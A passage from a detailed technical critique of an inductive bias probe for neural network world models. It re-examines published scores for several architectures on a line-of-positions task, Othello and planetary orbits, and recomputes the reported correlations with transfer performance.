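The probe can only test a world model that someone has already specified. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for finding the exact representation a model uses, since a low score is evidence against the specified world model but doesn't identify the right one. They suggest testing alternatives, such as the next-token partition, which groups states that allow the same legal moves. They also call for methods that construct a model's implicit world model automatically.

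Measures that don't require such a hypothesis tend to be less informative. Rudoler and colleagues point out that two earlier methods express inductive bias as a single number, which cannot distinguish between possible explanations for the bias.

Testing an alternative to the postulated world model may require new datasets. On the line, the next-token partition puts positions 2, 3 and 4 in one group and each end in a group of its own. It allows only 8 of the 32 labellings, because the other 24 give different labels to positions within the middle group. The five-position world model also allows those 8. A tester who wants to know whether a model generalises by the partition should therefore draw datasets from those 8. The tester should also choose the partition before looking at any predictions, because with enough groupings to try, one will probably fit the results by chance.

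## Reading the scores: positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues used the finite-state version of the probe to test five kinds of neural network on the line and on Othello. Almost every move the networks predicted was legal, but their probe scores varied widely, and some are easy to misread.

### The networks and their legal moves

The researchers trained separate networks for lines with two, three, four and five positions. Each training set had 10 million tokens, or about 100,000 sequences of 100 random legal moves. The Othello networks learned from 20 million games, and the researchers kept another 3.8 million for testing.

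The five kinds of network differ mainly in how they use earlier tokens. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary, stored as a list of numbers, after each one. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works the same way but has learned gates that control what it keeps and erases. Mamba and Mamba-2, from 2023 and 2024, also carry a fixed-size summary forward, but computers can run their updates in parallel. A transformer instead keeps a separate representation of each token and combines them through attention.

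On the line with five positions, the most probable next move was legal 100% of the time for all five networks. On Othello it was legal 99.2% of the time for the RNN, 99.6% for the LSTM and 99.9% for the other three. (The paper's main text gives about 90% for Othello in one place, which seems to be a slip, since it gives nearly 100% a few lines later.) *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 99.94%, for the transformer that Li and colleagues released. That fell to 98.67% just after a pass, which the list of moves does not show.

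Scoring only the top move makes a network look slightly better than it is, because the network also gives some probability to other moves, which may be illegal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how likely the same transformer was to produce an illegal move if it picked moves according to its own probabilities. The chance was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

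### What the two scores measure

The probe has one score for respecting state (R-IB) and another for distinguishing it (D-IB). For R-IB, the tester takes pairs of held-out inputs in the same state and finds how often a fine-tuned copy gives both inputs the same prediction. For D-IB, the tester takes pairs in different states and finds how often the two predictions differ. Both are averages over all the pairs and all the copies:

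- R-IB = the probability that m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)
- D-IB = the probability that m̂_D(x) ≠ m̂_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

For example, RR and RRLR both end at position 3 on the line, while RRR ends at position 4. If 90 of 100 copies give RR and RRLR the same prediction, that pair contributes 0.9 to R-IB. If 40 copies give RR and RRR different predictions, that pair contributes 0.4 to D-IB.

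The published scores can't be these raw shares. With only two possible predictions, at most about half of all input pairs can get different predictions. About 79% of pairs on the five-position line are in different positions, so the raw D-IB can't exceed 0.5/0.79, or about 0.63, but the LSTM's published score is 0.921.

Vafa and colleagues say they rescaled the scores but don't give a formula. Where they present the results, they describe 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. An appendix reverses this, but the first version must be right because they treat higher scores as better throughout. Fair coin flips for two states differ half the time, so the natural conversion is to double the raw D-IB, and to double the raw R-IB and subtract 1. The example's shares of 0.9 (R-IB) and 0.4 (D-IB) would both become 0.8. The percentages below assume this conversion.

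| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every input the same prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for every input | 0 | 1 |
| Knows the state and has a label for every state | 1 | 1 |

Neither score means much alone, since a learner that always makes the same prediction can get a perfect R-IB and one that predicts at random can get a perfect D-IB. A simple way to combine them is the *net score*, defined here as their sum minus 1. It equals twice the difference between how often predictions agree for inputs in the same state and for inputs in different states. The net score is 0 for both trivial learners in the table and 1 for the learner that uses the state.

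Vafa and colleagues summarize the scores differently, as R-IB divided by (1 − D-IB). This ratio becomes very large when D-IB is close to 1, even if the learner is mostly guessing. On Othello, an untrained RNN has an R-IB of 0.228 and a D-IB of 0.990, which gives a ratio of 22.8, while the highest ratio for any pretrained network is 3.1.

### Scores on the line

The next table gives the scores for five positions, with standard errors in parentheses. The untrained networks have the same design as the pretrained ones but start from random weights, so their scores show what a network can learn from the 100 fine-tuning examples alone.

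| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained | Net, untrained | Net, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 (0.026) | 0.574 (0.026) | 0.749 (0.027) | 0.803 (0.032) | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.456 (0.028) | 0.782 (0.021) | 0.718 (0.031) | 0.921 (0.030) | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Transformer | 0.268 (0.027) | 0.483 (0.031) | 0.742 (0.028) | 0.677 (0.034) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
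| Mamba | 0.260 (0.026) | 0.571 (0.023) | 0.771 (0.027) | 0.866 (0.029) | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 (0.026) | 0.617 (0.021) | 0.785 (0.026) | 0.864 (0.029) | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The pretrained LSTM gave two inputs at the same position the same prediction about 89% of the time, and two inputs at different positions the same prediction about 54% of the time. The ideal figures are 100% and 50%. The pretrained transformer's figures were 74% and 66%, so two inputs were only slightly more likely to get the same prediction if they shared a position. Yet both networks had scored perfectly at predicting legal moves.

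These results look better when compared with those of the untrained networks. All five networks had a higher net score after pretraining, so they learned something reusable about position by learning to predict moves. The transformer's gain was the smallest and the least certain. Its R-IB rose by 0.215, about five standard errors, but its D-IB fell slightly.

One plausible reason for the transformer's low score is that it has difficulty recovering an exact count. The position equals 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. A network with a running summary can track this by adding or subtracting one after each move. Attention instead takes weighted averages over earlier tokens, and after 100 moves a single extra R changes an average by only 0.01. The transformer can clearly predict legal moves despite this difficulty.

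Scores were high for the shortest lines and fell as the number of positions increased. The transformer scored below the other networks at every length. In MIT's article, Chang says the results for two and three positions showed "a pretty good inductive bias toward the actual state" and that the models diverged from it on longer lines.

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. With two positions, half of the possible labellings give both positions the same label. Almost any learner will then predict that label everywhere and get a perfect score for respecting state. With five positions, only 2 of the 32 labellings are like this. A learner that predicts the shared label when all its examples have the same one, and otherwise guesses, would have an R-IB of 0.5 with two positions and about 0.06 with five, although it ignores position in both cases. Its net score would be 0 each time. A tester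 who compares lines of different lengths should therefore use the net score or run untrained networks at each length. Vafa and colleagues report untrained baselines only for five positions.

The task also becomes harder as the line gets longer. With two positions, the most recent L or R determines the position, but longer lines require more of the history. With two or three positions, each position has its own set of legal moves, so a network that predicts the next move perfectly has to distinguish them all. With four, both interior positions allow all three moves, so predicting just the next move no longer requires the network to tell them apart.

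### Scores on Othello

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained | Net, untrained | Net, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 (0.016) | 0.632 (0.023) | 0.990 (0.002) | 0.797 (0.023) | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 (0.030) | 0.563 (0.030) | 0.681 (0.031) | 0.610 (0.034) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 (0.022) | 0.703 (0.025) | 0.843 (0.021) | 0.624 (0.033) | 0.55 | 0.33 |
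| Mamba | 0.303 (0.016) | 0.682 (0.021) | 0.929 (0.009) | 0.728 (0.027) | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 (0.019) | 0.653 (0.022) | 0.896 (0.016) | 0.694 (0.029) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

On Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for all five networks and raised R-IB for all but the transformer. The net effect for those four was clearly positive for the RNN and Mamba, and too small to distinguish from zero for the LSTM and Mamba-2. The transformer's R-IB barely changed, and its D-IB fell by 0.219, more than five standard errors. The LSTM did best on the line but has the lowest net score of the pretrained networks on Othello, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence of a good result in the other.

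The highest net score in the table belongs to a transformer that had not been trained on any Othello games before fine-tuning. This score probably reflects the choice of test inputs more than any suitability of transformers for Othello, because most pairs of inputs with different boards also differ in length. A transformer receives each token's place in the list as part of its input, so it can easily use length even with random weights. It could therefore do well on most pairs without computing which discs had changed colour.

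Pretraining did not remove information about the board, since an untrained network has none to remove. When *How High Is 0.6?* repeated the "mine" and "yours" test on Li and colleagues' network, which is smaller but was trained on the same kind of data, a linear probe was right 98.6% of the time. The pretrained transformer in the table also learned several other functions of the board more accurately than the untrained one.

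The scores do show that the pretrained copies gave the same prediction to different boards more often. They might have grouped boards by some coarser feature. They might also have distinguished the boards internally but given every unlabeled board the same default prediction. Or fine-tuning might affect pretrained and random weights differently, so that the same number of training steps takes the two networks to different stages of learning.

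The number of fine-tuning examples has a large effect on both scores. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Othello test with between 10 and 500 examples per dataset:

| Examples | Transformer R-IB | Transformer D-IB | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 | 0.43 |

For all five networks, R-IB was lower and D-IB higher with 500 examples than with 10. A likely reason is that ten random labels are often lopsided, so a copy does well by predicting the more common label for nearly everything. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the datasets are the same size. The number of training steps mattered much less for the transformer. With 100 examples, increasing the steps from 10 to 500 changed its R-IB from 0.775 to 0.714 and its D-IB from 0.585 to 0.629. No untrained scores have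 been published for the other dataset sizes, so it is unclear whether pretraining would still lower the transformer's D-IB with 500 examples.

### Testing whether networks group states by legal moves

A low D-IB shows that a network merges states, but not which ones. Vafa and colleagues tested one hypothesis suggested by the networks' training, that the networks merge states according to the next-token partition. On the five-position line, the networks would then merge positions 2, 3 and 4, which all allow every move.

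The researchers then split D-IB in two. One part covers pairs in different states that have the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs in different states that have different legal moves. If a network uses the partition, the first part should be lower. It was lower for every network in both domains:

| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Line, difference | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves | Othello, difference |
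|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.104 | 0.521 | 0.798 | 0.277 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.079 | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.091 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.084 | 0.458 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.169 | 0.485 | 0.729 | 0.244 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.694 | 0.141 |

Vafa and colleagues report that all ten differences are statistically significant. The standard errors alone don't make this obvious for the LSTM on the line, where the difference is only 0.079 and the two scores have standard errors of 0.051 and 0.034. But both scores come from the same fine-tuned copies, so comparing them within each copy could be more precise than the separate errors suggest.

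#### How much the partition explains

A significant difference can still account for very little of a low score. On the line, about 40% of the pairs in different positions have the same legal moves. The transformer's overall D-IB is the weighted average of its scores on these pairs and on the rest, 0.4 × 0.626 + 0.6 × 0.710, or about 0.68. If it had separated the interior positions as well as it separated the others, its D-IB would have been 0.710 instead of 0.677, closing about a tenth of its shortfall from 1. For Mamba, the same calculation accounts for half of the shortfall.

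On Othello, the partition by legal moves explains almost none of the transformer's shortfall in D-IB. Its D-IB averages 0.624 over all pairs and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves. These are so close that pairs with the same legal moves must make up about 1% of the total or less, and separating all of them perfectly would raise D-IB by less than 0.01. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from boards with different legal moves, which the copies also treated alike too often.

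The copies were more likely to merge two Othello boards if the boards had the same legal moves, but something else caused most of the merging. The Othello scores therefore support a weaker claim than Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the networks have an inductive bias towards the set of legal next moves.

#### Closeness as a rival explanation

The interior positions on the line are also close together. Two different interior positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.2 for pairs with different legal moves. A network that tends to give nearby positions similar labels would therefore produce the same pattern without using legal moves.

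A made-up example shows that the effect could be large enough. Suppose D-IB depends only on distance and is 0.6 for positions one step apart, 0.8 for two steps and 1 for anything further. The average is then 0.67 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.82 for pairs with different legal moves. This difference of 0.15 is larger than the actual difference for every network except Mamba, which has a difference of 0.17.

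Comparing pairs at equal distances would distinguish the two explanations. Positions 1 and 2 are neighbours, as are positions 2 and 3, but only the second pair shares the same legal moves. If D-IB is lower for that pair, closeness alone cannot explain the scores. The published averages don't include this comparison, but a tester could make it from the saved predictions without further fine-tuning.

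A new line of positions could separate them more clearly. If it had six positions and staying put were illegal at positions 2 and 5, those two would have the same legal moves despite being three steps apart. Positions 2 and 3 would be neighbours with different legal moves.

Othello has the same problem, because boards with the same legal moves probably also tend to have similar numbers of discs in similar places. A fair test would compare pairs of boards that have equal numbers of discs and differ on equal numbers of squares.

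#### Wrong boards with the right moves

Vafa and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by fine-tuning Othello networks to output the whole board. As training went on, they recorded how often the predicted board was completely correct and how often it allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The legal moves matched consistently more often than the full board did, and the Mamba networks often got the legal moves right but had trouble reproducing full boards.

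We would expect this from a network that records only as much of the board as it needs for the next move. But a board with one or two wrong squares will often have the right legal moves by chance, since many discs don't affect what the next player can do. The result should be compared with how often the legal moves stay the same when the same number of randomly chosen discs are changed on true boards. Only a higher rate than that would show that the network's errors fall disproportionately on discs that don't affect the legal moves.

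Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, provide better evidence on this point. They trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million random games and used linear probes to read the board from it. They called an occupied square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. The probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap was larger in later layers.

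The researchers also traced the source of the difference. Training can improve a network's record of a square at a given point in a game for three reasons: the record helps to predict the next move, it helps to predict later moves for which the network uses information from this point, or training is adjusting the same weights to record squares at other points in the game. The researchers repeated the training run and measured how far each reason moved the record of a square towards its final form.

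For useless squares, the contribution from the next move was indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The other two contributions were positive, so the network learned those squares too, though less well. A disc that has no effect now may determine which moves are legal several turns later, so tracking it can still be useful.

Rofin and colleagues present this as an explanation for the bias towards the next-token partition. It fits that bias, but it concerns what a network represents, and they did not fine-tune their network on new tasks. They also studied a single training run, so their confidence intervals don't show how much the result would vary between runs. For that network, their finding does rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, which is that the network stores nothing about the board except the set of legal moves.

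Cao and colleagues found something similar in the network that Li and colleagues released. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those to an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would have been legal for the opponent. A network that kept only a list of legal moves would not contain the information needed to tell these three kinds apart.

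### Local rules inside Othello networks

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the eight-layer Othello transformer from Li and colleagues computes the board state. They concluded that it probably relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One such rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies even if one of those discs is "mine", so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake.

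The network also has neurons that detect when a move is legal. There are 1,036 patterns on the board that make some move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the mover's own discs at the end. In three of the later layers, the researchers found neurons that detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, even counting only neurons devoted to a single move. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is a useful shortcut because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

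In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

To check whether the neurons mattered, the researchers switched off the ones that matched one pattern for a given square. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of moving there fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions that their trees describe, but the modest effect suggests that the network has other ways to reach the same answer.

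Two of this follow-up's five authors also worked on the 2024 study, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. Its method can find only simple rules. Singh and colleagues point out that Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit this description. Lin and colleagues likewise said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the local rules.

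Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 study to support their view that Othello networks rely on heuristics instead of the board. There are two reasons for caution. First, a collection of local rules may itself be an algorithm. A commenter on the original post observed that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If those checks ran in parallel, they could easily look like a mass of unrelated rules. Second, as another commenter noted, a transformer cannot feed its finished version of an earlier board back into the same calculation for the next move. The Othello network has only eight layers to account for up to 60 moves, so partial rules that correct one another may be close to the best it can do.

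The other reason is that the probe's definition of a world model doesn't specify how a network should compute the state. The local rules together produce a board that linear probes can read accurately, so their existence alone cannot explain why fine-tuned copies fail to use the board. The rules could still contribute to this failure if they leave the record of some squares wrong or uncertain until the last few layers, too late for a new output to make much use of it. In that case, predictions for inputs with the same board should disagree most often when the record of that board becomes accurate only in late layers. A tester could check this by applying linear probes to every layer.

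## Checking whether the score predicts performance on new tasks

A low probe score matters to someone who plans to adapt a network only if it predicts poor performance on tasks they care about. Vafa and colleagues report that it does, writing that "models with low inductive bias perform worse at transfer", meaning at learning new tasks. Their results show clearly that pretraining on Othello helps networks learn new tasks about the board. The evidence that probe scores predict which networks will learn these tasks best is much weaker, and some results suggest the opposite.

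### Three tasks about the Othello board

The researchers fine-tuned all five kinds of Othello network, both pretrained and untrained, on three new tasks. In each task the network reads a list of moves and answers a yes-or-no question after every move:

- **Majority Tiles:** are there more black discs than white ones on the board?
- **Board Balance:** does Black have more discs in the top half of the board than in the bottom half?
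- **Edge Balance:** does Black have more discs on the edge squares (presumably, more than White)?

For example, if Black opens with f5, the board has black discs on e4, d5, e5 and f5 and a white disc on d4. Black has the majority, with one disc in the top half and three in the bottom half, and there are no discs on the edge.

The next table gives the loss on each task. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. A network that always gave each of the two answers a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693. No standard error is above 0.005.

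| Network | Majority, untrained | Majority, pretrained | Board, untrained | Board, pretrained | Edge, untrained | Edge, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.492 | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.302 | 0.462 | 0.080 |
| LSTM | 0.436 | 0.232 | 0.305 | 0.164 | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Transformer | 0.497 | 0.100 | 0.340 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Mamba | 0.377 | 0.149 | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.099 | 0.027 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.379 | 0.069 | 0.258 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.012 |

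Pretraining reduced the loss in all 15 comparisons, often by a large amount. The transformer's loss on Majority Tiles fell from 0.497 to 0.100, which is like going from always giving the correct answer a probability of 0.61 to always giving it 0.90. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. Mamba-2 did best after pretraining, with accuracies of 97.0%, 97.6% and 99.5% on the three tasks.

Edge Balance is the easiest task. Even the untrained transformer was right 96.7% of the time, perhaps partly because the edges are empty early in the game, so the answer at that stage is the same for every game. In all three tasks, a network that gets a few squares wrong will usually still get the comparison right. Good performance therefore shows that a network has useful information about the board, but not that it represents every square correctly.

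Pretraining lowered the transformer's net score on Othello from 0.55 to 0.33, the largest fall among the five networks, yet the transformer improved the most on Majority Tiles. The RNN's net score rose the most, but it improved the least on that task. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the probe predicted transfer, though five networks are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Recomputing the correlations

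Vafa and colleagues correlate their summary ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), with the results on each task. They report correlations of 0.462, 0.610 and 0.970 with the three losses and conclude that the relationship is strong. However, they describe the correlations as unsigned, meaning that any minus signs were dropped. Their conclusion requires negative correlations, because lower losses are better.

The next table gives the ratio for each network, along with R-IB/D-IB, which appears in the caption of their transfer results.

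| Network | R-IB/(1 − D-IB), untrained | R-IB/(1 − D-IB), pretrained | R-IB/D-IB, untrained | R-IB/D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 22.80 | 3.11 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | 1.37 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 4.51 | 1.87 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Mamba | 4.27 | 2.51 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Mamba-2 | 4.50 | 2.13 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The correlation between two lists of numbers a and b, with means ā and b̄, is

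r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²].

For Edge Balance, let a be the first ratio and b the loss. The ten ratios have a mean of 4.85 and the ten losses have a mean of 0.098. The untrained RNN's ratio is 17.95 above the mean and its loss is 0.364 above the mean, so it contributes 17.95 × 0.364 = 6.53 to the top line. All ten networks together contribute 7.41. The two sums in the bottom line are 371.2 and 0.157, so

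r = 7.41 / √(371.2 × 0.157) = +0.97.

This matches the published figure in size, but the sign is positive, so a higher ratio went with a higher loss. The same calculation gives +0.47 for Majority Tiles and +0.61 for Board Balance. The correlations with accuracy are negative, at −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks with better probe scores therefore did worse on the new tasks by this measure.

The untrained RNN accounts for 88% of the top line for Edge Balance, and without this network the correlation falls from +0.97 to +0.41. Its ratio is also very imprecise. Its D-IB is 0.990 with a standard error of 0.002, and moving that score by one standard error changes the ratio from 22.8 to 19.0 or 28.5. A rank correlation, which limits the effect of extreme values by using only the order of the networks, is +0.38 with all ten included.

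| Summary of the probe scores | Networks | Majority Tiles | Board Balance | Edge Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-IB/(1 − D-IB) | All ten | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.97 |
| R-IB/(1 − D-IB) | All except the untrained RNN | +0.55 | +0.52 | +0.41 |
| R-IB/(1 − D-IB) | Five pretrained | +0.58 | +0.66 | +0.60 |
| R-IB/D-IB | All ten | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.75 |
| R-IB/D-IB | Five pretrained | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.81 |
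| Net score | All ten | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Net score | Five pretrained | +0.20 | +0.31 | +0.23 |

These are all correlations with loss, so negative values support the claim that the probe predicts transfer. The net score is almost uncorrelated with the first two losses across all ten networks, and weakly positively correlated with them across the five pretrained ones.

### Whether the other ratio supports the claim

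The ratio in the caption, R-IB/D-IB, is probably a typo, because all three published correlations fit the first ratio. For Majority Tiles, the caption's ratio would give a correlation of magnitude 0.69, but the published figure is 0.462. The caption's ratio does correlate with loss in the direction that Vafa and colleagues claim, so it might have supported their conclusion if they had used it.

R-IB/D-IB is also a poor measure of success on the probe, because failing to distinguish states can raise it. A learner that uses the state perfectly scores 1 on both, so its ratio is 1. A learner that gives almost every input the same prediction might have an R-IB of 0.9 and a D-IB of 0.1, for a ratio of 9. A negative correlation between this ratio and loss therefore isn't evidence that networks transfer better when they generalise by state.

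Across all ten networks, R-IB has a correlation of −0.53 with loss on Majority Tiles, which supports the claim, but D-IB has a correlation of +0.68, which goes against it. Dividing one score by the other combines these into a single negative correlation, even though only the R-IB result supports the claim.

Pretraining could produce both relationships without any direct link between the probe and transfer. It lowered all three losses, lowered D-IB for every network and raised R-IB for most. Any comparison that mixes pretrained and untrained networks will pick up these differences. Comparing only pretrained networks removes this problem but leaves five cases, so even a correlation of −0.77 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to +0.35.

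### A second set of published results

Another version of the paper gives different numbers for Othello. In it, Vafa and colleagues describe the training set as 7.7 million tokens, which is only about 130,000 games at 60 moves per game. The networks' top moves were legal between 89.0% and 91.5% of the time. The main text's figure of about 90%, which looked like a slip, matches these results.

Pretraining again lowered the loss for every network on every task, though usually by less. The transformer's loss on Majority Tiles fell from 0.413 to 0.249, again the largest improvement of any network on that task, and its net score again fell the most.

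In this version, the caption defines the ratio as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and the published correlations between this ratio and the three losses are 0.441, 0.759 and 0.577. Recomputing them from the tables gives +0.44, +0.76 and +0.58, which confirms that the researchers used this ratio. The signs are again the opposite of what their conclusion requires. Without the untrained RNN, whose ratio is 18.5 here, the correlations fall to +0.30, +0.52 and +0.38.

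Comparing the two versions also shows how little we can conclude from five networks. In the version with 20 million games, the correlation between the simple legal-move test and loss on Majority Tiles is −0.98 across the pretrained networks, far stronger than for any summary of the probe scores. In the other version, the same correlation is +0.04. Anyone who had only the results from 20 million games could easily have concluded that the legal-move test predicts transfer very well.

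The published correlations do not support using a probe score to choose between networks. The probe might still predict transfer to tasks that depend on exact boards.

### Designing a better validation

A better study would need many more networks. If the true correlation were −0.5, it would take about 29 independently trained networks to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. These should all be pretrained and should vary in size, random starting weights and amount of training data. The researcher should analyse any untrained networks separately. Comparing networks of the same kind would also help, because transformers and RNNs may differ in both probe scores and transfer for unrelated reasons.

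The researcher should choose one summary of the scores before looking at the transfer results. The net score is a reasonable choice because trivial learners score 0 and it stays bounded as D-IB approaches 1. The researcher should report correlations with their signs and confidence intervals, and include a plot showing every network so that an outlier like the untrained RNN is obvious.

More varied tasks would make the test fairer. Losses on Majority Tiles and Board Balance have a correlation of 0.97 across the ten networks, so the two tasks are close to being one test. Tasks that depend on the colour of particular discs would test finer knowledge of the board. If a task comes with far more labelled examples than the probe's 100, networks may learn much of what they need during fine-tuning, and their inductive biases will matter less.

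A control task that does not depend on the board would help separate knowledge of the board from general ability to learn. For example, the model could predict whether the last move was in the top half of the board, since games with different last moves can reach the same board. If the probe measures a bias towards the board, its scores should predict performance on the board tasks better than on this one. The researcher should also check whether the probe predicts performance better than the legal-move rate does, since that rate takes much less compute to measure.

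Lovering and colleagues varied how hard a feature was to extract and checked how much evidence networks needed before relying on it. Researchers could study the inductive bias probe similarly by saving copies of one network throughout pretraining and testing whether changes in its probe score predict changes in how well it learns new tasks.

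## Testing planetary orbits: continuous scores and the force law

R-IB and D-IB depend on whether two inputs share a state, but two planetary orbits almost never do. Vafa and colleagues therefore defined a more general score that measures whether a network's predictions for two inputs are as similar as the inputs' states imply. They applied it to a transformer that predicts planets' positions, then tested the same transformer on one function of the state, the force of gravity.

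### The general score

With 100 synthetic datasets there are 100 fine-tuned copies, so each held-out orbit has 100 predictions. If the network generalises by state, two orbits in similar states should get similar predictions from every copy, whichever function that copy learned. *Extrapolative predictability* measures how well the predictions for one input predict those for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m̂_D(x)), m̂_D(x′))]

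E_D is the average over datasets, ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and h is a function that converts the first prediction into a guess at the second. The tester chooses a set H of allowed conversions, and the formula uses the best one. Because of the minus sign, a score of 0 means the second prediction is perfectly predictable from the first, and lower scores mean it is less predictable.

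Suppose three copies predict 1, 2 and 4 for x, and 1, 4 and 4 for x′. With squared error and no conversion, the errors are 0, 4 and 0, so Î is −4/3.

The choice of H matters. Suppose the synthetic labels are linear functions of the state, and the state of x′ is twice the state of x. The correct outputs for x′ are then always twice those for x, so if H included h(y) = 2y, that function would perfectly predict the outputs for x′ from those for x, even if the two states were far apart. For orbits, Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only h(y) = y.

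The oracle, which fits a function g in G to the true states, provides the standard of comparison:

m*_D = argmin_g (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(g(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The tester computes its extrapolative predictability, I*, in the same way as the network's. The last step is to group pairs of inputs by I* and average Î within each group. For pairs with I* between s and s̄, the score is

IB(s, s̄) = E[Î(x, x′) | s ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s̄]

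When this average is plotted against I*, the curve for a network that behaves like the oracle lies on the 45-degree line. Weather forecasters use a similar plot to check that it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance.

The published definition lets s range from 0 upwards, but I* is never positive. Dropping the minus signs fixes this small error.

### R-IB and D-IB as special cases

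Suppose outputs are 0 or 1, G contains every function of a finite set of states, and ℓ is 1 if two predictions differ and 0 if they match. Without conversion, Î is minus the probability that a copy gives the two inputs different predictions.

The oracle always gives two inputs in the same state the same prediction, so I* is 0 for such a pair. If two states have independent coin flips as labels, and both appear in the dataset, the oracle's predictions differ half the time and I* is −½. The curve therefore has only two points:

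- At I* = 0, the network's average is R-IB − 1, and the ideal value is 0.
- At I* = −½, the network's average is −D-IB, and the ideal value is −½.

These are the raw scores, before rescaling. The ideal raw D-IB is ½, which supports the earlier assumption that the published D-IB is twice the raw share.

### Computing and reading the curve

For orbits, Vafa and colleagues use distances in place of Î:

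1. Sample 2,000 held-out inputs.
2. Compute the distance between the oracle's predictions for each pair of inputs.
3. Divide the range of these distances into 20 bins of equal width.
4. Average the distances between the network's predictions for the pairs in each bin.

If each input's 100 predictions form a list, the Euclidean distance between two lists is the square root of their summed squared differences. With squared error and no conversion, this distance equals 10√(−Î), so ranking pairs by it uses the same information as the formal score.

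The oracle's distances have a simple interpretation. Suppose two states differ by d₁ to d₆ in their six components, and the weights w₁ to w₆ come from a standard normal distribution. The average squared difference between the two correct outputs is then

E[(Σ wₖdₖ)²] = Σ dₖ²

This is the squared distance between the states. The match is only approximate when the weights are the best of 50 sets, as in the recipe for continuous states. The curve therefore shows whether the network's predictions differ more when the Newtonian states are farther apart.

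| Learner | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|
| Recovers each function of the state | The 45-degree line |
| Gives every orbit the same prediction | Flat at zero |
| Makes predictions unrelated to the state | Flat above zero |
| Recovers each function but halves every output | A straight line with half the slope |
| Recovers each function with random errors | Too high on the left, close to the line on the right |

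The left end of the curve corresponds to R-IB and the right end to D-IB. The last two learners use the state but still miss the 45-degree line, so distance from the line alone is a harsh measure. A tester should also report the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which does not depend on the slope.

### The orbit network

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They chose orbit shapes to match those of known planets around other stars and ignored the planets' slight pull on one another. Each sequence has 1,000 observations of the planets and the star, taken weekly in half of the sequences and every six months in the other half.

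The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next bin. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, and training took 25 passes through it on eight high-end graphics processors.

The network predicts orbits very well. The next table gives its mean squared error on 200 held-out trajectories, along with the errors of two simple rules.

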